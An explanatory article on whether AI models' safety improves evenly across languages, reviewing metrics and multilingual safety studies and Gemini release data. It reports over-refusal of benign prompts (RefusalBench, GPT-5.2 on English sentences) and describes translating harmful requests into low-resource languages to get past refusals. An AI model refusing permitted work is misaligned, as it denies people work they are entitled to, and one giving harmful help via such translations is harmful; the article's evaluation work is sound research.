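# Do newer AI models become safer equally for all languages, dialects and subjects?

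## What does it mean for safety to improve unevenly?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. Developers also train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions for building a weapon. Developers usually publish safety test results with each new version, and the results often improve. But the overall score is an average over many test requests, most of which tend to be in English and a few other widely written languages.

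Safety improves unevenly when a new version of a model improves more for some kinds of input than for others. A new model might give far fewer harmful answers than the old one in English but only slightly fewer in Swahili. The same could happen between standard Arabic and a spoken dialect of it, or between a familiar subject and an obscure one. Uneven improvement is hard to identify, partly because the conclusion can reverse depending on how one calculates the difference between two rates.

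### Where safety behaviour comes from

A chat model gets its safety behaviour in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it learns to predict text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's training data includes more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). It lists the web archive Common Crawl among the sources and describes the mixture as multilingual "with strong English coverage". Pretraining gives a model its command of languages and much of its knowledge, including dangerous knowledge, but does not teach it to refuse requests reliably.

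That habit comes mostly from safety training. Developers show the model good answers to harmful and harmless requests, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the better ones are rewarded. The boundary between the stages is not sharp. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. Training also does not work equally well in every language. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states, "Output quality varies by language."

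The last layer of protection sits outside the model and consists of classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for signs of danger. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers. In Anthropic's own apps, when one of these detects a risky topic, such as one in cybersecurity, the request goes to an older model and the user gets a notice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar combination of trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse.

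Each layer could work better in one language than in another, so a safety figure means little without knowing which layers were active in the test. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) shows the effect of one layer, the system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds before the user's first message). Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, worse than the 96.94% for its predecessor, Fable 5. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer site, the two models were nearly equal, at 99.53% and 99.54%. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra classifiers.

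### Counting safe and unsafe answers

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines the request. The unsafe response rate is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful answer. A low refusal rate does not imply a high unsafe response rate, because some answers are neither refusals nor harmful. In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) tested five models in the 24 official languages of the European Union. A judge model, which is a language model that grades other models' answers, sorted the replies into accepted, rejected and unclear. Unclear replies included nonsense, misunderstandings and cases where the model did not understand the language. A model that understands Maltese poorly may therefore rarely refuse harmful requests and still give little usable help with them.

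*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a multilingual testing exercise from 2026, found generally weaker safeguards outside English. Some replies in Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and other languages gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions anyway. A grader who looks only for the warning would wrongly count those replies as refusals. Anthropic's test avoids this problem by grading whether the answer facilitated the harm. Subtracting its harmless response rate from 100% gives an unsafe response rate of 5.33% for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt.

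Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it looks harmful. It can make a model seem safer by raising its refusal rate. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested three successive versions of Claude Opus on the same 141 prompts about biological research, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but version 4.7 refused 76.6% of the benign prompts, up from 32.9%. Refusals of the dual-use prompts, which models are meant to refuse, were already at 100%, so the additional refusals did not improve protection on these prompts.

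Each of these rates depends heavily on the set of inputs it describes. An input population is a group of inputs that share a language, dialect, subject or format, such as requests in Swahili or questions in Iraqi Arabic. Anthropic's headline figures pool seven languages and 16 policy areas. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) takes another team's harmlessness scores for early chat models in ten languages and adds each model's worst language to the table. ChatGPT had a better average than Google's PaLM-2, 85.6 against 82.2, but its worst score was 62.6 and PaLM-2's was 70.1, so someone choosing a model by its weakest language would have picked PaLM-2.

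### Resource level

Researchers who compare languages usually order them by resource level, meaning how much text exists in each. Kanepajs and colleagues measure this by a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A language is high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) applies the same thresholds to a wider set of languages. The percentages below come from Kanepajs and colleagues, and the languages listed without a percentage come from Yoo and colleagues.

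| Resource level | Share of Common Crawl | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | above 1% | English (43.8%), German (5.3%), Polish (1.8%), Czech (1.03%) |
| Medium | 0.1% to 1% | Swedish (0.68%), Greek (0.56%), Estonian (0.13%), Hindi, Bengali |
| Low | below 0.1% | Latvian (0.088%), Irish (0.007%), Maltese (0.004%), Swahili, Tamil, Urdu |

Three resource tiers hide large differences between languages: English has roughly ten thousand times the share of Maltese. They also separate similar languages, such as Estonian and Latvian, which are in different tiers though their shares are close. Labels also change over time. Bengali is medium-resource here, but the older safety benchmark MultiJail lists it as low-resource.

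A language's share of Common Crawl is a stand-in for how much text in that language a model trained on, which nobody outside the company can see. Common Crawl has labelled only HTML pages, assigning each to its main language with an automatic detector that covers 160 languages. Most of the world's languages therefore have no label, and a dialect is generally counted as part of the language it belongs to. Developers also add their own data. Yoo and colleagues point out that Qwen3, a model from a Chinese laboratory, probably trained on more Chinese than the Common Crawl share suggests, and OpenAI generates artificial text for languages where specialised data is scarce.

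*BYOL* (2026) instead defines resource levels by the number of words in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection built from Common Crawl. It sets minimums of 100 billion words for high-resource languages, 2 billion for mid-resource and 5 million for low-resource, with an "extreme-low" tier below that. Word counts are better for comparisons over time, because a language can gain a lot of text without increasing its share when English is growing too. Still, most safety studies that cite a resource level mean the share of Common Crawl or something close to it, and from here on the term refers to the three tiers in the table.

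### A gap, and a change in the gap

People often confuse two questions: whether a model is less safe in some language than in English, and whether that difference grew or shrank when the developer replaced the model with a newer one. Even a large study of a single model can answer only the first.

The safety gap is the difference in unsafe response rate between one input population and a reference population, usually English. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) uses a similar measure, each model's refusal rate in English minus its refusal rate in Somali on the same 100 harmful prompts. A positive result means the model refuses more often in English. Using the same requests in each language prevents differences in the questions from being mistaken for differences in the model's behavior.

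For two versions one needs four rates. Let E₁ and E₂ be the unsafe response rates in English for the old and the new version, and S₁ and S₂ the rates in a second language. The old gap is S₁ − E₁ and the new gap is S₂ − E₂. The change in the gap is a difference of differences:

D = (S₂ − E₂) − (S₁ − E₁)

If D is negative, the gap has narrowed, and if it is positive, the gap has widened. Rearranging the terms gives D = (E₁ − E₂) − (S₁ − S₂), which is the improvement in English minus the improvement in the second language. The gap therefore changes exactly when the two languages improve by different amounts.

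The existence of a gap does not determine D. If English falls from 10% unsafe to 2% and the second language falls from 30% to 22%, both improve by 8 percentage points and D is zero, but the second language is still 20 points worse. If both languages start at 10%, and English falls to 2% while the other falls to 6%, a gap opens even though speakers of both languages are better protected. D can also favour the second language when neither language has improved. If English worsens from 10% to 15% and the second language stays at 30%, the gap narrows by 5 points. This case matters in practice because new versions sometimes score below their predecessors, as Fable 5.1 did.

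All four rates must also come from the same test. Anthropic notes that its figures for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because it routinely updates its evaluations. Subtracting a rate in last year's report from one in this year's would therefore mix changes in the model with changes in the test.

### One change on three scales

Even when all four rates are trustworthy, which language improved more can depend on whether the change is measured in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. If the unsafe rate falls from 10% to 2% in English and from 30% to 20% in a second language, the second language improves more in percentage points (10 versus 8), but English improves more relative to its starting rate (80% versus about 33%).

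The gap has narrowed slightly in percentage points, from 20 to 18, but it has widened greatly as a ratio. An unsafe answer used to be three times as likely in the second language as in English, and now it is ten times as likely.

The third scale is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. At an unsafe response rate of 20%, the odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, which means one unsafe answer for every four safe ones. Taking the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so halving the odds lowers the log-odds by about 0.69, whatever the starting point. Log-odds are zero at a rate of 50% and negative at lower rates. Unlike percentages, they have no lower limit and keep falling as the rate approaches zero.

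| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| English, unsafe response rate | 10% | 2% |
| Second language, unsafe response rate | 30% | 20% |
| English, log-odds | −2.197 | −3.892 |
| Second language, log-odds | −0.847 | −1.386 |
| Gap in percentage points | 20 | 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 3 | 10 |
| Gap in log-odds | 1.35 | 2.51 |

The three scales disagree because each implies a different result for the second language if it had improved exactly as much as English. The share of unsafe answers in English fell by 8 percentage points, and the same fall would have taken the second language to 22%. English also lost four fifths of its unsafe answers, and the same proportional cut would have taken the second language to 6%. The odds of an unsafe answer in English fell by a factor of about 5.4, which would have taken the second language to 7.3%. The second language actually ended at 20%,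 so it improved slightly more than English in percentage points but much less in proportion and in odds. The scales can disagree only when the result is between 6% and 22%, because all three would show a widening gap above that range and a narrowing gap below it.

Public health researchers know this problem from comparing disease rates between social groups. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, showed that the absolute and relative differences between two groups can move in opposite directions when a disease becomes rarer in both. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* explains that the measures diverge when the better-off group has the larger relative decline but not the larger absolute one. In the example, English is the better-off group, and its decline is larger in relative terms (80% against 33%) but smaller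 in absolute terms (8 percentage points against 10).

Both measures are valid, but they suit different purposes. Percentage points are right when the concern is how many people come to harm. Out of 1,000 harmful requests in each language, the new version gives 80 fewer unsafe answers in English and 100 fewer in the second language, so the second language has gained more by this measure. Estimating how many people are harmed also requires knowing how many such requests people send in each language and how often an unsafe answer leads to injury.

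The ratio suits questions of relative protection, such as whether speakers of the second language get the same share of the benefit from new safety work. In this example they do not. But the ratio is unstable when rates are tiny. A rate of 0.5% is five times a rate of 0.1%, yet the difference is only four answers in a thousand. The ratio also depends on whether one counts failures or successes. Developers often publish harmless response rates, which in the example rise from 90% to 98% in English and from 70% to 80% in the second language. Dividing the English rate by the other gives 1.29 for the old version and 1.23 for the new, so this ratio moves closer to equality even though the ratio of failure rates moves further from it.

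Log-odds do not have that second weakness, since swapping safe for unsafe only reverses the sign. Their main use is in statistical modelling. Kanepajs and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a model in which the log-odds of an outcome rise or fall in a straight line with another quantity, here the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. Unlike a straight line fitted to percentages, a logistic curve cannot predict an impossible rate, such as one below zero. The researchers also fitted a straight line as a check and got similar results. Few people have a feeling for a gap of 2.51 in log-odds, however, so a study that models on this scale still has to convert its findings back into rates. Anyone who has the four rates can compute all three measures, but the rates cannot be recovered from a published ratio or difference alone.

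## Are models less safe in languages with little text?

Studies from 2023 found fairly clear evidence that models, all now obsolete, were less safe in languages with little text. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) tested four chat models on 14 kinds of safety problem in ten widely spoken languages and found unsafe answers to 8.0% of the English prompts and 22.9% of the others. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the MultiJail benchmark, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to give harmful answers in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

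Results for newer models are more mixed. Many tests still find large safety gaps between languages, especially for African languages. But some recent models are less safe in English than in Bengali or Hausa. Some of the apparent weakness in smaller languages also comes from bad translations or from how researchers count and grade answers.

### Requests that fail only in translation

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For each model, the study took the harmful requests that the model answered safely in English and measured how often it answered the translations unsafely. Requests that already failed in English were excluded because translation did not cause those failures. Mean failure rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

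These figures count requests that went from safe to unsafe and ignore any that went the other way, so they don't measure the safety gap. A model might answer 80% of requests safely in both English and Hausa, with the safe ones determined by chance in each language. Its safety gap would be zero, yet 20% of the requests it answered safely in English would get unsafe answers in Hausa. Some would get unsafe answers even if asked again in English, because models usually pick their words partly at random.

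The measure is also a poor way to rank models. Migone tried three ways of conditioning on English safety, and nine of the ten models changed rank even though their answers stayed the same. To see how this can happen, suppose a test has 100 harmful requests, 60 blatant and 40 subtle. In English, Model A answers all the blatant requests and 35 of the subtle ones safely. In translation, it fails on 6 of those blatant requests and 21 of those subtle ones, so its failure rate is 27 out of 95, or 28%. Model B answers only the 60 blatant requests safely in English and fails on 9 of them in translation, a rate of 15%. Model B looks better because it failed on every subtle request in English, which excludes those requests from its translation failure rate. On the 60 requests that both models answered safely in English, Model A fails on 10% in translation and Model B on 15%.

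The quality of the translations is a more serious problem. Machine translation into a language with little text sometimes repeats one phrase over and over or produces a sentence that has lost its meaning. The model then has no clear harmful request to refuse, but a grader who knows the English original may still count its reply as unsafe. Migone found that failures were concentrated in certain language families, and in much the same ones for most models. But the languages where models seem weakest also tend to be those where the translations are garbled, so this pattern alone cannot show whether the models or the translations are responsible.

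Poor translation alone cannot explain why one model performs poorly in a language family where another performs well, because all ten models received the same translations. These differences between models remained significant under every control that Migone applied.

Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual training data (Welo Data, 2026). The company benefits if developers conclude that they need more such data. This is a reason to look closely at the study's design, though it does not make the results wrong. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes the design of what appears to be the same evaluation. The company used commercial machine translation to translate English prompts from existing datasets, and had people check samples of the output. An automated grader then scored more than 210,000 answers, or about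 266 for each model in each language.

In that account, the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages, two large African families, than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If a model gave unsafe answers to 30% of requests in the Indo-European group, the rate in the African group would be 41% to 45%. Welo Data attributed the pattern to differences in the amount of available data, but Migone's later finding about degenerate translations is a competing explanation. A small gap between languages does not show that a model is safe, since Welo Data also found that the models whose unsafe response rate rose least, by under 6 percentage points, were unsafe in every language, including English.

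### Fourteen prompts in four West African languages

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, avoided faulty machine translation by writing prompts directly in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, and used them to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, but about 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Faruna points out that Yoruba has the most text online of the four and Igala the least, which would fit an explanation based on training data.

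With only 14 prompts per language, though, a single answer changes the refusal rate by 7 percentage points. If a model refuses 7 of the 14, its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The results for all four languages fall within that range, so their order could easily be due to chance. The drop from English is large enough to take more seriously, but two features of the study's design probably exaggerate it.

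First, the English prompts were direct requests, while the others placed the request in a culturally familiar setting, such as a story or a historical account. Faruna argues that language is the main cause, but the comparison cannot establish that because the framing changed along with the language. Second, the program that sorted the answers searched for English phrases of refusal, so it could count a polite refusal in Yoruba as compliance. It also treated answers of fewer than 20 words as refusals, so it could count a short compliant answer as a refusal.

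Faruna defines the paper's summary measure as 1 − R_L/R_EN, where R_L is the refusal rate in the other language and R_EN is the rate in English. For Igala this gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61, but the paper reports 0.55, which is the English rate minus the Igala rate.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

A model may have a high failure rate in Swahili because it is unsafe in every language, because the requests are hard to recognise as harmful, because it handles Swahili badly, or because it handles only certain requests badly in Swahili. The Stanford University study *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these causes using item response theory. Exam designers use this branch of statistics to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Here the models are the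 students, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct.

The researchers gave MultiJail's 315 requests to 61 configurations of models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Each request was in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. A configuration is a model with particular sampling settings, which control how random its word choices are. The researchers used up to four settings per model, so the 61 configurations come from only 16 base models. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, which produced 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 served as the judge model and labeled each answer safe or unsafe. On a sample of 300 answers, two of the researchers agreed with its labels 93% to 97% of the time.

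The equation for the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The first pair of terms describes the model and the next three describe the difficulty of the prompt.

| Term | Varies with | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | Configuration | How safe the configuration is in general |
| δ (delta) | Configuration and language | How much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) it is in this language |
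| β (beta) | Request | How hard the request is to answer safely in English |
| γ (gamma) | Language | The difficulty that the language adds to every request |
| τ (tau) | Request and language | The extra difficulty of this request in this language |
| α (alpha) | Request | How sharply the request separates safer from less safe configurations |

The logistic function σ turns log-odds into a probability, so the expression inside the outer brackets is the log-odds of a safe answer. When ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of a safe answer is 50%. A large α makes that chance rise or fall steeply as ability moves away from difficulty. For English, the researchers set δ, γ and τ to zero, which leaves α(θ − β).

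Suppose a configuration has θ = 2 and a request has β = 0.5 and α = 1. In English the log-odds are 1.5, so the chance of a safe answer is 82%. In Swahili, let δ = −0.3, γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.4. The log-odds fall to (2 − 0.3) − (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.6, and the chance falls to 65%. Raw rates would also show this 17-point drop, but the equation splits it into three parts. In this example, the request's own difficulty in Swahili (τ) contributes more than either the language in general (γ) or the model's particular weakness in it (δ).

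The answers alone cannot determine that division. Adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from every τ in Swahili would leave all the predictions unchanged. To prevent this, the researchers picked 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for them. For the other requests, they used a starting assumption that pulls most values of τ towards zero unless the data strongly suggest otherwise. γ and δ can offset each other in a similar way, so the estimates of δ are better for comparing two configurations in Swahili than for deciding whether one configuration is safer in Swahili than in English. Raw rates are a more direct guide to the second question.

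The term for request and language together, τ, improves the predictions. On answers not used to fit it, the full equation gave a randomly chosen safe answer a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one 94% of the time, compared with about 89% without τ. So some requests are harder in particular languages than one could predict from the model, the request and the language separately.

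### Models that are least safe in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. If all ten languages were equally safe, we would expect about six by chance. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. GPT models were more often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the older studies.

The difference is large for Grok. Across its 16 configurations, the unsafe response rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. In the eight configurations that do not reason before answering, the rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. DeepSeek gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall, so English ranking last matters much less for DeepSeek.

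The count of 22 configurations makes the reversal look more widespread than it is, because configurations of one base model differ only in their sampling settings and are likely to share its weaknesses. The 16 Grok configurations probably represent four base models, and the four DeepSeek configurations probably represent one. The reversal therefore appears in perhaps six or seven of 16 base models, most of them from one company.

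Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on part of XSafety, Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which has different requests and shares only four languages with MultiJail. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. But eight Grok configurations were no longer among them, and eight GPT configurations now were. The reversal therefore also occurs outside MultiJail, but which models show it depends partly on the requests.

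The models do not appear to have been safer in Bengali or Swahili just because they failed to understand those languages. The researchers checked this for Grok, the only family with signs of such confusion, by using a second model to separate real refusals from confused replies. They found confusion in 2.2% of cases. Correcting for it changed the unsafe response rate by less than 1%, and English remained 6 to 9 percentage points less safe than the low-resource languages. They also read 300 pairs of answers from configurations that did worst in English. The English answers gave detailed help, while the answers in low-resource languages were short refusals.

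Weaker models are more likely to seem safe in a language because they don't understand it. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that the unsafe response rate of Aya 101, an open multilingual model, was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. The model understood very little Yoruba, with a comprehension score of 0.28, so the low rate isn't evidence of good safety training. In the same test, GPT-4o mini's unsafe response rate was 18% in English and 41% in Yoruba.

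*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) also found that Claude Opus 4.5 was safer in Hausa, a low-resource language. Said and Sani wrote 60 harmful requests about threats familiar in Nigeria, such as local kinds of fraud, and worded each one four ways, so each model answered 240 prompts per language. Native speakers wrote the Hausa versions, which avoided machine translation errors.

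| Model | Safe answers in English | Safe answers in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.1% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 30.8% |

The evidence that GPT-5.1 is less safe in Hausa than in English is much stronger than the evidence that Claude is safer. Claude gave about 89 safe answers in English and 107 in Hausa. If the two sets are treated as independent samples, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. GPT-5.1 gave about 109 safe answers in English and 74 in Hausa, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

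Comparing the answers to each prompt in both languages would be a more precise test, but the paper's published counts are too inconsistent for that. The paper lists 18 prompts that GPT-5.1 answered safely in English and unsafely in Hausa, but the number of safe answers fell from 109 in English to 74 in Hausa, so there must be at least 35 such prompts.

Said and Sani suggest that Claude refuses more often in Hausa because it is less certain what the request means. If so, it might also refuse harmless requests more often in Hausa, and its higher score would partly reflect over-refusal. They could not test this because all their prompts were harmful.

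Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) tested harmless prompts in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* and found over-refusal only in English. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete the same 4,900 neutral sentences about social groups in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 times in English (3.4%) and never in Swahili. Gemini refused nothing in either language. Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. The researchers interpret the refusals as a habit tied more to certain English words than to the meaning of the sentence.

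Swahili speakers got better service here because there was no reason to refuse. But if refusals depend on English words, the model could also fail to refuse dangerous requests in Swahili, and an experiment with harmless prompts cannot rule that out. GPT-5.2 produced stereotypes at nearly the same overall rate in both languages, 43.4% in English and 44.8% in Swahili, but on race and ethnicity the rate rose from 39.2% in English to 51.2% in Swahili. Fewer refusals in Swahili may explain some of that increase, because a model that declines to finish a sentence does not add a stereotype to it.

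### Why the studies disagree

The four studies of harmful requests differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Languages compared with English | Prompts in those languages | Grader | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migone | 78 low-resource languages | Machine translations | Automated grader | 21.9% to 44.4% of requests answered safely in English fail in translation |
| Faruna | Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Igala | Written directly, with added framing | Search for English phrases | Refusals fall from about 90% to between 35% and 55% |
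| Zhang and colleagues | Nine, from Chinese to Javanese | MultiJail's human translations | GPT-5.2 | English is the least safe language for 22 of 61 configurations |
| Said and Sani | Hausa | Written by native speakers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Safer, less safe or about equal, depending on the model |

The choice of languages explains some of the conflict. Migone looked only at low-resource languages, while most of the Stanford study's languages have far more text. Even in the Stanford data, the languages with the least text, Javanese and Swahili, had the largest shares of requests that were harder than in English after allowing for the general difficulty of the language. Leaving out the 40 anchor requests, the shares were 44% in Javanese, 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. In low-resource languages, the same prompt also more often drew a safe answer on one try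 and an unsafe one on another. Testing each prompt only once can easily miss this.

But the languages cannot be the whole explanation, because studies disagree even about Hausa. In Faruna's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused far less often in Hausa than in English, but in Said and Sani's test, Gemini 3 Pro was about equally safe in both languages. The newer model may have better safety training in Hausa. The tests also used different prompts and graders, so they cannot show whether Gemini improved.

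Translation quality looks unimportant in the Stanford study and important in Migone's, and both findings may be right. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.10 between translation quality and τ, a request's extra difficulty in a given language. Squaring that correlation shows that translation quality accounts for about 1% of the variation in τ. However, most of MultiJail's translations are good. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of them and found only 40 to be poor or unintelligible. When translation quality barely varies within a dataset, it cannot explain much of the variation there, even if very bad translations have a large effect. The 1% figure therefore does not carry over to machine translations into 78 low-resource languages.

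Bad translations did affect the results where they occurred, with an average τ of 0.58 for poor translations and 0.13 for good ones. The researchers found six severe mistranslations among the 50 most extreme cases. One changed a phrase about starting a car without its key to one about warming the car up. A model does nothing wrong by answering the mistranslated question helpfully, but a judge may still grade the answer as a response to the original request.

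A correct translation can also change how threatening a request sounds. The native speakers looked at 30 well-translated requests with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some mentioned American institutions or slurs, and others seemed less threatening or more formal in the second language. Because there are so few examples, Zhang and colleagues treat these mismatches as a plausible cause of some extreme cases, not as a general explanation.

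Errors by the judge can create an apparent safety gap where none exists. Suppose that a model's true unsafe response rate is 10% in both English and Swahili, and that the judge correctly classifies 95% of both safe and unsafe answers in English but only 85% in Swahili. Among 100 English answers, it would flag 9.5 of the 10 unsafe ones and wrongly flag 4.5 of the 90 safe ones, for a measured rate of 14%. The measured rate in Swahili would be 22%, an apparent gap of 8 percentage points.

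Differences in accuracy of this size have occurred. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng's judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, detected signs of stress in social media posts with 90.3% accuracy in English but 82.3% in Swahili translation, though the translations may account for some of the drop. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a ten-language test by several governments in which judge models and human experts disagreed most in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has a lot of text online, so judges can be unreliable in high-resource languages too.

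In the Stanford study, native speakers checked the judge's verdicts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but the researchers relied on Google Translate for the other languages, including Swahili and Javanese. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the results for Grok, given the reading of 300 pairs, but smaller differences in Swahili and Javanese are less certain.

Model family is the best supported explanation, because different models show opposite patterns on identical requests and translations. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two small open models on the same items with the same judge. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe requests in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, although Turkish has more text online than Bengali. Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe requests at similar rates in all the languages, but it wrongly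 refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

The results in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) vary even more. The table gives the success rate (%) of attacks from a translated safety test against three of the paper's open models.

| Language | Llama-70B | Olmo-32B | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Chinese | 12.2 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
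| Czech | 1.7 | 11.3 | 0.3 |
| Estonian | 0.8 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Bengali | 6.8 | 15.6 | 0.4 |
| Amharic | 5.0 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

Llama-70B did worst in the table's two most widely spoken languages and best in Estonian. Olmo-32B was more than twice as vulnerable in Estonian as in English, while gpt-oss resisted nearly every attack in all six languages. The low figures for Amharic may be misleading because the percentages exclude degenerate answers, which some models often produce in that language.

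Nobody has shown why the model families differ. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently. The share of the web written in Swahili or Estonian is not enough to predict how safe a given model will be in that language, and a safety gap in one company's model is weak evidence of a gap in another's.

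## Do newer models improve as much in other languages as in English?

Newer models sometimes improve less in other languages than in English, and sometimes more. When Google moved from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, violations of its safety policies fell by 10.4 percentage points on a general text test but rose by 0.2 points on a multilingual one. When it moved from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash in July 2026, results improved four times as much on the multilingual test as on the general one.

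These figures are more directly relevant to the question than most studies of safety gaps, because they compare an old version of a model with its replacement. But Google publishes only the changes, not the underlying rates, so the figures can be interpreted in several ways.

### Nine Gemini releases

A model card is a developer's description of how it built and tested a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes two automated safety tests, a general one called "text to text safety" and a multilingual one. They measure violations of Google's policies on child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Later cards report the same two tests.

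The table shows changes in percentage points, and a negative number means fewer violations. The last column is the multilingual change minus the general change, so a positive number means that the change was worse on the multilingual test. This column would equal D, the change in the safety gap, if the general test were entirely in English and the multilingual test entirely in other languages.

| New model | Compared with | Card published | General test | Multilingual test | Difference |
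|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | −10.4 | +0.2 | +10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | December 2025 | −3.1 | +0.1 | +3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 Pro | February 2026 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.5 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | −1.18 | −1.84 | −0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | May 2026 | −3.9 | −2.6 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | −8.14 | −0.92 | +7.22 |
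| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | July 2026 | −1.35 | −5.45 | −4.10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | August 2026 | +1.17 | −0.48 | −1.65 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | September 2026 | −0.4 | +5.4 | +5.8 |

The general test had the better result in five releases and the multilingual test in three. In the ninth release, Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither score changed by more than about a tenth of a point, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

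The two models with the largest gains on the general test, Gemini 3 Pro and the small, cheap model in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), barely improved on the multilingual test. Flash-Lite gained 8.14 points on the general test and less than one point on the multilingual test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports a smaller gap, with a gain of 3.1 points on the general test and a loss of 0.1 on the multilingual test. The model in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) improved more evenly, with a multilingual gain two thirds the size of its general gain.

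Some newer models improved more on the multilingual test than on the general one. The clearest case is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), which reports a multilingual gain of 5.45 points. The multilingual advantage was much smaller in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), at about two thirds of a point. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports slightly worse results on the general test and slightly better results on the multilingual test.

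Across the nine releases, the correlation between the changes in the general and multilingual results is 0.06, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell in proportion and 0 means no linear relationship. The general result was therefore almost no help in predicting the multilingual one. With only nine releases, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so there could still be a fairly strong relationship.

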